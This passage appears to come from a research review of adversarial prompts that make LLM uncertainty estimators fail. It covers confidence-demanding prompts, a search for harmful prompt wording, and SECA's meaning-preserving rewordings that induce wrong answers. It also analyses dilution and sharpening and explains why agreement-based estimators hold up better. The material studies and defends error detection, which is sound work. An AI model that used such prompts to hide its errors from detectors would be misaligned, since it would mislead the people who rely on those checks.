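Other prompt searches have had mixed results on new questions. Yang and colleagues often found that accuracy was 5% to 20% higher on the questions used for the search than on test questions. Zhou and colleagues used 100 questions to select the best 10 of 200 truthfulness prompts, and the advantage of those prompts carried over well to the other 717 questions.

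The remedy is to measure the damage again on questions that weren't used to choose the prompt, as Bakman and colleagues did. Their published results are averages over five runs on 1,000 test questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and the search used no mathematics questions. The search also didn't use 13 of the 16 estimators they could run on GPT-4o-mini. So the selection effect doesn't inflate the published damage. Noise may, however, have kept them from choosing the most harmful of the 15 prompts.

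Bakman and colleagues don't report the scores from each round or the effect of the hand-written prompt on GPT-4o-mini, so it's unclear whether the search made the prompt far more damaging or hardly changed its effect.

They also didn't try the searched prompt on Llama-3-8B. Each model got its own prompt, so a difference between the two models' results could come from the model or from the wording. Evidence from ordinary prompts suggests that transfer is far from automatic. Yang and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K alongside a longer sentence that Zhou and colleagues' method had produced. On Google's PaLM 2-L the short one won, by 71.8% to 58.8%. On text-bison, another Google model, the longer one was slightly ahead, by 65.6% to 64.4%. (The sentence came before the answer on one model and before the question on the other, which may explain part of the switch.)

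The worst prompt found in 15 attempts shows that at least this much harm is possible, but a longer search might find more. Yang and colleagues normally run 200 rounds with eight prompts in each. In one run they found a strong instruction in round 6 and a better one in round 107, with scores still rising. Small changes in wording can also affect scores a great deal. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two scored only 49.4%. However, Zhou and colleagues saw diminishing returns as they went from 4 candidates to 128, so a search a hundred times as long might not find a much more harmful prompt.

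The result therefore shows that a search that uses little compute can find a harmful prompt. An estimator that still detects errors under this prompt could fail under other wordings.

### Searches that leave the question's meaning alone

Some researchers would object that a prompt like this isn't a fair test, because a model that sounds certain on request is following instructions. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial attack" for prompts that put an instruction such as "Respond falsely" before a question. A false answer to such a prompt reveals little about how the model handles an ordinary user's question, because the model has done what it was told.

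The objection is weaker when the target is the error detector. The hand-written prompt specifies only how the model should speak, so if the detector stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, it has failed, even if the model was following instructions. The searched prompt is a harder case because it includes an instruction not to worry about accuracy. Any extra wrong answers result partly from the model following that instruction, which is another reason to track accuracy separately.

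Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by adding no instruction. Their search rewords the question itself. For an original question $x_0$ and a chosen wrong answer $y^*$, it looks for a rewording $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x}\ \log P(y^*\mid x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad x\text{ means the same as }x_0\text{ and reads naturally}$$

One language model proposes rewordings of the prompt. Whenever a rewording makes the wrong answer more probable than the best one so far does, a stronger model checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The search keeps the most effective rewordings that pass and repeats the process. On most models, the gains level off within 30 rounds.

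They tested this on 347 multiple-choice questions that all the target models normally got right. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 30 tries produced a wrong choice with a false or unfaithful explanation. The success rate rose from 10% with the original questions to 37% with the rewordings on Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 64% to 81% on Llama-3-8B. Two people who reviewed a sample of the meaning check's decisions agreed with only 77% and 68% of the rewordings it had accepted.

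Liang and colleagues searched for rewordings that produce wrong answers and didn't test any uncertainty estimators. But their objective directly raises the probability of a wrong answer, so a successful search may well produce the confident errors that log-probability scores miss. Such a rewording would also be hard to filter out, since it contains no suspicious instruction. However, an attacker needs a separate search for each question, with a wrong answer chosen in advance and the right one supplied to the checker. A confidence-demanding prompt takes one search, and the attacker can then put it in front of any question, including ones whose answers the attacker doesn't know.

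## What the prompts did to 19 uncertainty estimators

In the main test, Bakman and colleagues used the hand-written sentences for Llama-3-8B and the prompt found by search for GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from GSM8K, with and without its prompt, in five runs. The researchers scored every estimator by PRR.

The prompts made the ordering worse, most of all for estimators that use token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini. The ordering worsened least for estimators that only compare the texts of repeated answers.

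Bakman and colleagues chart the means and standard deviations of these results but don't give the size of the drops in their text. They call the drops significant but report no statistical test. The direction of the effect is therefore clear, but not how well the estimators could still detect errors.

### Which estimators lost the most

The paper sorts the 19 estimators into four families and describes the results family by family.

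| Family | Estimators | Effect of the confidence-demanding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-based | Length-normalised log-probability, MARS, LARS, entropy, semantic entropy, SentSAR, SAR | Hit hardest on GPT-4o-mini |
| Agreement-based | Eccentricity (two versions), degree matrix (two versions), sum of eigenvalues, kernel language entropy, Self-Detection | Most resilient family |
| Self-checking | P(True), stated confidence | Less resilient than agreement-based |
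| Internal-state (Llama-3-8B only) | INSIDE, Attention Score, SAPLMA | Less resilient than agreement-based |

Four of the seven probability-based estimators (entropy, semantic entropy, SentSAR and SAR) sample five answers and use their token probabilities. The prompts' effect on an estimator therefore seems to depend on whether its score uses token probabilities, not on whether it uses one answer or several. The discrete variant of semantic entropy would be a good test of this. Bakman and colleagues didn't include it, although Self-Detection applies the same formula to a model's answers to five paraphrases of the question.

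The probability-based family lost the most, but it also contains some of the best estimators. In a separate experiment on ordinary questions, the best estimator on GPT-4o-mini had a PRR of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.69 on GSM8K. Without the trained estimators, the best results were 0.74 and 0.64. LARS, which is probability-based, is the only trained estimator that runs on GPT-4o-mini, so it must have been the best on both datasets. An operator who picked an estimator by its results on ordinary questions would therefore have picked from the family most exposed to the attack.

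How well an estimator handles a change of subject doesn't predict how well it withstands the prompt either. The thresholds for MARS and semantic entropy held up fairly well when the calibration questions changed from trivia to mathematics, yet both estimators belong to the family that the prompt hurt most. Eccentricity also did well in that test, but it belongs to the family that the prompt hurt least. The prompt results are for whole families, so an individual estimator may have done better or worse than its group.

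The result for self-checking is harder to interpret. P(True) and stated confidence each need a second call to the model, with a new prompt that describes the model as "honest", shows it the question and the answer, and asks for a judgment. Bakman and colleagues don't specify whether the demand for confidence was also in that second call. If it was, the model was told to be confident while judging its own answer. Otherwise, the demand could affect the score only by changing the answers the model judged.

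### Typos and earlier conversation did little harm

An estimator might lose accuracy on any input that looks unusual, whatever it asks for. Bakman and colleagues tested two harmless kinds of change on the same models and questions. The first replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted a random character in the question. The second put three earlier questions and the model's answers before the new question, as in a chat. The earlier questions were either the same type as the new one or from the other set, such as mathematics before trivia.

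One or two typos barely affected most estimators. Earlier conversation also did little or no harm to most of them, except Attention Score, which is computed from the model's attention patterns. In some cases the conversation helped. When GPT-4o-mini had just answered three mathematics problems, the probability-based estimators did better on the next one, perhaps because the earlier problems served as worked examples. A different addition to the prompt made the same estimators much worse on this model.

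The test was large enough to detect fairly small drops in AUROC. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and an estimator's AUROC is 0.80, chance moves the measured value by only about 0.015 from one run to the next, and averaging five runs reduces that further.

The length of the added text can't explain the damage, because three earlier questions with their answers usually add more text than a few sentences about confidence. But neither harmless change was an instruction, and the experiment didn't test a neutral instruction, such as a request to answer politely. Any new instruction might therefore have done some of the same harm.

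### Rewording without a demand for confidence

Other researchers have partly filled that gap by changing the wording of prompts without asking for confidence. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compared five kinds of confidence estimate on eight Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral models. They had a language model write ten paraphrases of each statement or question, and kept about eight after removing repeats and any that changed the meaning. They also translated the inputs into French and Polish. They reasoned that a model that is sure Paris is a city in France should be equally sure that Paris is a French city. They found that confidence was often unstable across inputs with the same meaning.

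Bakman and colleagues cite this as earlier evidence of the instability they observed, but the support is weaker than it appears. Mahaut and colleagues tested whether a score stays the same when the wording changes, and a score can change a lot without ranking wrong answers above right ones. Their probability estimate also differs from the one in the 2025 experiment because it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the question or statement, not in the model's answer. A paraphrase changes the text being scored, so some change in the score is expected.

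*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) kept each question fixed and reworded only the instruction. The ten versions of the instruction were all bland, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". Eleven models answered 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The models whose size is known have between 7 and 123 billion parameters. They all generated the most likely token at each step, so any change in an answer came from the instruction.

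The measure isolates the score from the answer. For each question $x_i$, Xia and colleagues kept only the instructions $t_m$ that produced an answer $y_i^{(m)}$ with the same meaning as the answer to a default instruction. They then took the standard deviation of the confidence $f$ across those instructions and averaged it over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{Robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}_m\!\left(f(y_i^{(m)},x_i,t_m)\right)$$

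A value of 1 means the confidence never changed. The lowest possible value is 0.5 because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The table shows the averages over all models for six of the ten estimators, next to their AUROC.

| Estimator | Robustness, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Robustness, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
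| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| SAPLMA | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Attention Score | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Most values look small. Under bland rewording, the length-normalised likelihood had an average standard deviation of about 0.05, a tenth of the maximum. Variation of that size still matters on a live service where every user words the instruction differently. If the wording adds independent, normally distributed noise with that standard deviation, two answers whose scores should differ by 0.10 will be ranked in the wrong order about 8% of the time. SAPLMA, a small classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token of the answer, varied almost three times as much on TriviaQA.

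But a score can be highly robust on this measure and still be poor at detecting errors. Attention Score hardly changed, but on TriviaQA it was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a calibration method, passes every likelihood through the same increasing function, so AUROC is the same with and without it. Robustness still rises from 0.95 to 0.99, because the function squeezes the scores closer together. The measure therefore can't show whether a reworded prompt damages the ranking of answers.

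Estimates for a single question can also vary much more than the averages suggest. Xia and colleagues asked Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model which element has the symbol Ti. Its answer had the same meaning under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 1 under five and 0 under the other five. P(True) ranged from 0.01 to 0.84, and the length-normalised likelihood ranged from 0.79 to 1.00.

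Stated confidence was more sensitive to how the researchers asked for it than to how they asked for the answer. Robustness was 0.986 when they changed the answer instruction and 0.913 when they changed the request for a confidence rating, for instance from "probability" to "certainty" or from numbers to phrases like "Almost Certain".

Xia and colleagues left out agreement-based estimators, so none of this tests the main contrast in the 2025 experiment. Those estimators need several answers to produce one score and therefore don't fit a measure that compares the scores of individual answers.

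Two smaller results come closer to a neutral control. *I-CALM* (2026), which covers prompts that let a model decline to answer, tested paraphrased instructions on GPT-4o-mini, the model most harmed by the attack. The paraphrases changed the calibration of its stated confidence only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether merely asking for a confidence rating changes a model's internal probabilities. It had no significant effect on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions and used in most products, and small effects on models without that training.

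Confident language doesn't always change the ranking. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) reports that inserting phrases of certainty, such as "Undoubtedly it is", had a similar effect on the log-probabilities of factual and nonfactual answers, while phrases of uncertainty lowered the log-probabilities of nonfactual answers more. An equal shift preserves the ranking, so the damage that Bakman and colleagues found must come from an unequal shift and may depend on the exact wording of the demand.

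### Changed answers and missing refusals

A drop in PRR can come from changed answers as well as from worse uncertainty scores, and Bakman and colleagues don't report accuracy for either model in the main test. They chose PRR partly because it suits comparisons between sets with different proportions of right and wrong answers. This keeps the comparison fair if the number of errors changes, but not if the new errors are harder to detect than the old ones.

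The prompts are likely to change the answers. Even the bland instructions in Xia and colleagues' experiment often did. On TriviaQA, 88% of the instructions led to an answer with the same meaning as the default, but only 64% did on PopQA, which includes many questions on obscure subjects. A prompt that tells GPT-4o-mini not to care whether its information is accurate could well change more answers. On mathematics problems, asking Llama-3-8B for "clear and direct answers" might lead it to skip some of its working, and models often make more mistakes when they skip steps.

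Refusals also complicate the results, because Bakman and colleagues left them out of the scoring. A demand to avoid hesitation may turn some refusals into guesses, which are then scored.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions without the prompt, 600 of them correctly, and an estimator has an AUROC of 0.80. With the prompt it also answers the remaining 100 and gets them all wrong, while nothing changes on the first 900. If the estimator finds the guesses easy to spot, and each has a higher uncertainty score than 95% of the right answers, AUROC rises:

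$$\frac{300\times0.80+100\times0.95}{400}\approx0.84$$

If the guesses look the same to the estimator as right answers, the 0.95 becomes 0.50 and AUROC falls to 0.725. In both cases, the estimator treats the original 900 answers as before, but users receive 100 wrong answers in place of 100 refusals. Neither AUROC nor PRR measures that harm.

However, such prompts don't necessarily reduce the number of refusals. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* found that inserting phrases that express certainty hardly lowered the probability that models would say they couldn't answer, and "Undoubtedly it is" raised it on one of the question sets. Bakman and colleagues don't report how many questions each model refused with and without their attack, so the size and direction of its effect on refusals are unknown.

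The searched prompt could also affect the grading, because it fills the answers with emphatic language. If the tone influenced the grader, some wrong answers would be marked as right, and PRR would fall even if the estimator had flagged them correctly. This is less likely because the grader is given a reference answer. Xia and colleagues also instructed their grader, GPT-4o, to ignore expressions of confidence. Its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 93% and 90% of a sample of 200 answers.

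Their method also suggests a way to settle the matter, which is to compare the ranking with and without the prompt on only those questions where the answer kept its meaning. The same answers would then be right and wrong in both conditions, so any fall in PRR would have to come from the scores. But the comparison would cover only the questions on which the model's answers are most stable, and it would miss any harm the prompt does by creating new errors.

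### Two models and two prompts

Each model got its own prompt, so probability-based estimators may have lost heavily on GPT-4o-mini either because its token probabilities are easier to disturb or because the prompt found by search for that model is more harmful. Comparing estimator families within one model is safer, because every estimator faced the same prompt.

Both models date from 2024, and Bakman and colleagues call for tests on others. They say they used only two because their computing power was limited. The paper's Llama experiments took about 800 GPU hours in total, a modest amount for a company that relies on such estimators.

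No one appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison on the leading models of 2026. Biéchy and colleagues come closest. They attack large reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and target black-box estimators, which work without access to the model's probabilities or internals. Their study can show whether agreement among answers can be attacked in newer models, but not whether token probabilities are still the weaker signal.

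Evidence on harmless changes extends to somewhat newer systems. Xia and colleagues included two reasoning models that Mistral released in December 2025, and the length-normalised likelihood was as steady on them as on the other models, with a robustness of 0.95 on TriviaQA in both groups. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies short phrases that go with overconfidence and reports that suppressing them improved calibration in most of the models tested, including reasoning models. AUROC also improved in many of them. If less confident wording helps a reasoning model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, a prompt that calls for more confident wording could plausibly make that separation worse.

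## Why token probabilities are easy to disturb

Every token probability depends on the whole prompt, so an instruction about tone can change it substantially even when the answer's wording stays the same. A model that reliably identifies Canberra as the capital of Australia may still give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word of its reply, because it would normally start with "The capital of Australia is". Requesting a one-word reply can raise that probability to nearly 1 without adding to the model's knowledge.

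Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the size of this effect. They had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four sets, then held each answer and its grade fixed and computed the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. Their score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, ranks answers the same way as the mean log-probability. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. AUROC rose for every combination of model and question set, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757.

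They also built up that prompt one part at a time. The table shows the average score and AUROC when the answer follows the word "Guess:".

| Prompt before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| With the rest of the reply template | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| With a request for a probability as well | 0.732 | 0.757 |

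Telling the model to give only a short guess made the largest difference, probably because it rules out the full sentences it would otherwise write. Asking for a probability raised the average score by a further 0.07 but barely changed the ranking. This is close to the kind of rise described earlier, which makes a fixed threshold less reliable but doesn't affect a ranking.

None of these prompts demands certainty, but the one that Bakman and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini tells the model to embellish, whereas the wording that improved the ranking told the model to give only the answer. Changing the prompt moved the comparison between token scores and stated confidence at least as much in four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters as in the smaller ones. In base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 cases, so some of the sensitivity may come from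 that training.

Bakman and colleagues chose their prompts expecting overconfidence to affect the log-probabilities, the answers and the model's internal states. They measured how much the prompts damaged the ranking but didn't test how the damage occurred. The demand for confidence may fill the answer with emphatic words that dilute the score, or it may actually increase the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer.

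### Dilution by emphatic wording

A model might give two answers of two tokens each, a right one whose tokens both have probability 0.95 and a wrong one whose tokens both have probability 0.5. It might then wrap each answer in 18 tokens of emphasis, such as "It is absolutely beyond dispute that...", where each added token has probability 0.9.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
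| Mean log-probability, answer tokens only | −0.051 | −0.693 | 0.642 |
| Mean log-probability with 18 filler tokens | −0.100 | −0.164 | 0.064 |

The gap shrinks tenfold because the answer now makes up 2 tokens out of 20. In general, if $k$ answer tokens have mean log-probability $a$ and $m$ filler tokens have mean log-probability $b$, the score is

$$\frac{k\,a+m\,b}{k+m}$$

and the difference between two answers with the same filler is $k/(k+m)$ times what it was.

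If every answer contains the same filler at the same probabilities, the gap shrinks but the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one. However, a threshold of −0.3 that used to flag the wrong answer will no longer do so. The ranking gets worse when the filler varies between answers, which it usually will.

Suppose nine filler tokens in ten are practically certain, and one in ten is a free choice, say between "undoubtedly" and "certainly", where the word the model picks has a probability of 0.35. The filler's average is the same as before, to within rounding. Each free choice subtracts about 1.05 from the sum of the log-probabilities. The right answer's sum is otherwise 1.28 higher, so the wrong answer scores higher whenever the right answer's filler contains at least two more free choices than the wrong answer's. If the tokens vary independently, this happens about 20% of the time,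 and AUROC for a set of answers like these would drop from 1 to 0.80, even though the model's confidence in its facts has not changed.

Real filler could do less harm than this, because a model might assign a lower probability to "without a doubt" after an answer that it gave little probability. The emphatic words would then carry some information about the error. Real filler could also do more harm, since a model told to be emphatic may write far more than 18 extra tokens.

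Averaging token log-probabilities can strongly compress a model's confidence, even with ordinary sentences. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models on 7,731 facts, such as the country where a person died. They put each candidate answer into the same sentence, computed the log-probability of the whole sentence, and converted the results into probabilities for the candidates. Summing the log-probabilities over all tokens gave a wide range of confidences, but when they averaged instead, the confidence of OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, never exceeded 0.5.

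The arithmetic is the same as in the example. If two ten-token sentences differ by 3 in total log-probability, the more probable one gets a confidence of 0.95 when log-probabilities are summed but only 0.57 when they are averaged. Averaging also made the models choose the right candidate less often, but candidates differ in length, so dilution may not be the cause.

Dilution would also explain why semantic entropy fell with the other probability-based estimators, even though it groups answers by meaning. Suppose all five samples mean the same thing. In the version that rescales the group probabilities to add up to one, the single group has probability 1 and the score is 0, whatever words surround the answer. The formula Bakman and colleagues give has no rescaling step, so the score in this case is minus the logarithm of the summed sentence probabilities, and every extra word with a probability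 below 1 changes it.

The difference between the two prompts is also consistent with dilution. Only the GPT-4o-mini prompt asks for "emphatic language". The Llama-3-8B prompt asks for "clear and direct answers", which should make replies shorter if it affects their length at all. The probability-based estimators degraded most on GPT-4o-mini, though the two models may also differ in how easily a prompt disturbs them.

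If emphatic wording hurts log-probability scores through dilution, it should also hurt them much more on TriviaQA than on GSM8K. A trivia answer may consist of two tokens, so 18 extra tokens reduce the original text's share to 10%. A worked solution to a mathematics problem may already run to 100 tokens, and 18 more reduce that share only to about 85%. Bakman and colleagues describe drops across datasets but don't discuss whether they were larger on trivia.

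### Scores that concentrate on the answer

If filler is the problem, an estimator that gives it little weight should hold up better. MARS multiplies each token's log-probability by a weight that reflects how much the token contributes to answering the question:

$$\log \bar P(s\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,\log P(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

The length-normalised score is the special case in which every weight is $1/L$. If the two answer tokens in the example instead share half of the total weight and the 18 filler tokens share the other half, the right answer scores −0.078 and the wrong one −0.399. The gap is 0.321, five times as large as with equal weights. The right answer's filler would need at least 12 more free choices than the wrong answer's to reverse the order, which almost never happens.

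A more radical approach uses one token and ignores the rest. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, look at the position where the answer proper begins, take the 100 most likely tokens there, rescale their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to one, and compute

$$\varphi_{\text{first}}=1-\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{100}p_i\log p_i}{\log 100}$$

The score is 0.85 when the model splits probability evenly between two candidates for the first token, 0.96 when it gives one 0.95 and the other 0.05, and 1 when it gives a single token all the probability.

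Gabriel and Wang tested the first-token score on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset combinations, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two scores as matched. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token score alone. These results suggest that for short factual answers, most of the usable information is present at the first token of the answer. A score averaged over a long, emphatic sentence mixes that token with many others that carry little information about whether the answer is correct.

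The first-token score is also only weakly correlated with answer length (−0.11 to −0.25). On PopQA, the correlation nearly disappeared once Gabriel and Wang accounted for wrong answers tending to be longer. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

They didn't test the score under a demand for confidence, which could lead the model to open its answer with a word like "Undoubtedly". Their rule for finding the start of the answer skips spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", but it wouldn't skip that word. The score would then measure how probable "Undoubtedly" was compared with openings such as "Without question", which has little to do with whether the answer is correct. An operator would need a better way to locate the answer, such as a second program that marks the words stating it. Like other confidence scores, this one also misses errors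 that the model makes with high confidence, as Gabriel and Wang point out.

The 2025 experiment offers little support for the idea that weighting protects an estimator. Its 19 estimators included MARS and SAR, both of which give more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. If dilution were the whole explanation, both should have been clear exceptions within the probability-based family. Bakman and colleagues mention no exceptions. That is weak evidence, because they discuss families of estimators rather than each method, and because a weighting scheme developed on ordinary answers might give emphatic words too much weight.

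Kim and Kang's result is a stronger reason for caution because their score covers only the answer tokens, with no filler, and still rose from 0.149 to 0.732 when the text before the answer changed. They also tried using only the probability of the first answer token. This changed the AUROC difference between token scores and stated confidence by 0.026 to 0.070 on average, depending on the prompt, while changing the prompt shifted it by 0.189. Isolating the answer removes dilution, but the probabilities of the answer tokens still depend on the instruction.

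### A sharper distribution over answers

Those probabilities could change in a way that hides errors. Suppose a demand for certainty raises each token of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.97 and each token of the wrong one from 0.5 to 0.9. The gap in mean log-probability between the two answers falls from 0.642 to 0.075, almost as far as with 18 filler tokens. An operator who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this change from the effect of filler, even though here the model has become more likely to give the wrong answer, not just wordier.

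Instruction tuning sharpens the distribution. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They measured the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ answer options, divided by $\log M$ so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. The table gives the results for MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, with the base model's figure first.

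| Model | Accuracy (%) | Entropy over options | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 0.430 → 0.131 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 0.680 → 0.328 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.5 → 5.9 |

For a question with four options, a drop in entropy from 0.430 to 0.131 corresponds to a rise in the leading option's probability from about 0.85 to 0.97, if the other three are equally likely. Qwen's accuracy, however, did not change. Entropy fell and calibration error rose in all nine pairings of model and test, although some tuned models also answered noticeably more questions correctly.

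This shows that a language model can become much more confident without becoming more accurate. The evidence is only indirect for prompts, because tuning changes the model's weights and an instruction doesn't. Proskurina and colleagues also report calibration rather than ranking quality, so their results don't show whether the sharper probabilities are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because a tuned model often already assigns 0.97 to its top option, pushing it further towards certainty would mostly affect the questions where its confidence is still low, which are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

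Tests with words of certainty are closer to the attack, and their results are mixed. Kissling and colleagues inserted "certainly" or "possibly" into their factual sentences, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan", and also tried openings such as "I'm 100% confident that". "Certainly" made the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters less overconfident, the opposite of what would happen if words of certainty simply sharpened the distribution. "Possibly" improved calibration more consistently than openings that expressed low confidence as a percentage.

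The insertions also changed which answers the models preferred. Average accuracy across all models fell even when the inserted words expressed confidence, by 1.4 percentage points with "certainly" and 3.6 with "I'm 100% confident". It fell by 2.7 points with "possibly" and 5.6 with "I'm 0% confident". The largest single drop was 15 points, for Gemma 7B with "I'm 25% confident". Larger models were more sensitive to the insertions than small ones.

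In the attack, a prompt tells the model to be certain. Kissling and colleagues instead included the word of certainty in the sentence whose probability they measured, and they had the models choose among fixed candidates rather than write their own answers. Still, the results make it hard to assume that confident language pushes probabilities in the same direction on every model.

Higher stated confidence also doesn't necessarily mean sharper probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 30 models, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer averaged only 0.135 across individual questions, so the two shared less than 2% of their variation. As described earlier, criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence and weakened this correlation further. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the probabilities rose or fell in response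 to those remarks, so the result doesn't show whether a change of tone sharpens them.

Asking base models to rate their confidence slightly lowered the probability they assigned to their chosen answer. The average was 0.617 without the request and 0.569 or 0.596 with it, depending on the template. A request for a rating is much milder than an order to sound certain, but if mentioning confidence reliably sharpened the distribution, the average should have risen.

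A prompt can raise the probability of a particular wrong answer when its wording favours that answer. Liang and colleagues' search found rewordings that did this without adding any instruction. But a prompt that demands confidence doesn't name an answer, so it can make a wrong answer more probable only by strengthening a preference the model already has, or by changing that preference in an unintended way.

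### How to tell dilution from sharpening

Sharpening and dilution would affect repeated answers differently. In the example of sharpening, the total probability of the two-token wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.81. The chance that all five samples repeat it then rises from 0.1% to 35%, so an estimator that relies only on disagreement would miss the error far more often. Under pure dilution, the samples contain the same answers as before, with more words around them. The agreement-based estimators were the most resilient in the 2025 experiment, which suggests that sharpening on this scale wasn't the main cause of the damage. Milder sharpening could still have contributed, alone or together with dilution.

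LARS may instead have failed because of its training data. Its network learned from 18,000 example answers. If those were written in an ordinary tone, an emphatic answer would be unlike any of them, and LARS could score it wrongly even if the token probabilities still contained all the information needed.

Researchers could separate dilution from sharpening with existing methods. To test for dilution, they would score the emphatic answers using the answer tokens alone. If the ranking recovered, the filler had caused the loss. To test for sharpening, they would take answers the model gave without the demand and compute the probabilities of those same tokens with the demand in front of the question, as Kim and Kang did with their prompts. Because the text would be fixed, any loss of ranking quality would have to come from the answer tokens, not from filler. This is easy to do with an open model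 such as Llama-3-8B.

Kim and Kang found that an answer scores higher under the prompt that produced it, which complicates the second test. The score is higher because the model chose its most likely tokens under that prompt. They compared cases where two prompts had led the same model to different answers. The answer from the prompt that asks for a probability scored 0.318 higher than the other answer under that prompt, but 0.121 lower under an instruction that asks only for a short guess. If a demand for confidence changes the model's answer, the original answer will therefore look doubtful when researchers score it under the demand. The answers most likely to change are probably the uncertain ones, many of them wrong, so the test could make the detector look better than it is. To avoid this, researchers would have to restrict the test to questions on which the model gives the same answer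 with and without the demand.

The same effect matters in the attack. When an instruction makes a model switch to a wrong answer, whether from a right answer or from another wrong one, it does so by making the new answer likely. In Kim and Kang's data, the models' wrong answers had an average token score of 0.658 under the prompt that produced them, not far below the 0.833 of their right answers.

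## Why agreement among repeated answers holds up better, and where it fails

Agreement-based estimators do not use the token probabilities that emphatic wording changes. In the earlier example about the first modern Olympic Games, three of the five sampled answers were Athens, one was Paris and one was Olympia. A model told to sound certain might write "It is beyond dispute that Athens hosted them" three times and be just as emphatic about Paris and Olympia. The answers would still form groups of three, one and one, so the discrete semantic entropy would still be 0.95.

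Agreement is also hard to fake, because the software draws each answer separately and the model can't see the other four while it writes one. An instruction to sound sure can make every guess read like a fact, but it doesn't help the model give the same guess each time. If each draw has a 60% chance of producing "Athens", the five answers will usually not all match, however firmly the model words them.

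This plausibly explains why agreement-based estimators were the most resilient family in the 2025 experiment, although Bakman and colleagues didn't test it. Researchers could check by grouping the answers by meaning, with and without the demand for confidence, and comparing the groups.

A change of tone can still affect the groups by removing hedges. Suppose five sampled answers are "Athens" three times, "Paris" once and "Athens, or possibly Olympia" once. The hedged answer probably forms its own group. An instruction to avoid hesitation may turn it into plain "Athens". The two groups then contain four answers and one, and the entropy drops from 0.95 to 0.50, although the model has gained no information.

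### Semantic entropy keeps part of the weakness

Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning, but the full version weights the groups by token probabilities, and it belongs to the family of methods that the prompts hurt most. Kuhn and colleagues expected the grouping to reduce the influence of unimportant words, but acknowledged that those words would still have too much.

Bakman and colleagues' formula averages $-\ln P(c\mid x)$ over the groups. Suppose the bare answers Athens, Paris and Olympia have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model adds the same 18 emphatic tokens to every answer, each token having probability 0.9. On a second question, all five samples give the same correct answer with a probability close to 1, but the model adds 36 such tokens.

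| Score | Samples split 3-1-1 | All five samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy, with or without emphasis | 0.95 | 0 |
| Full semantic entropy, no emphasis | 1.24 | 0 |
| Full semantic entropy, with emphasis | 3.14 | 3.79 |

When the emphatic words are included, the full version gives a higher uncertainty score to the question the model knows than to the other question. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length would remove most of this effect, but it would bring back the dilution described in the previous section. Rescaling the group probabilities to add up to one, as Farquhar and colleagues do, cancels the effect of the emphatic words only if they are equally probable in every group.

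### When the prompt makes the model repeat one answer

Agreement stops being informative if the prompt changes which answers the model gives. If an answer has probability $p$ on each draw, all $n$ samples give it with probability $p^n$.

| Probability of the answer on each draw | All 5 samples agree on it | All 10 samples agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% |
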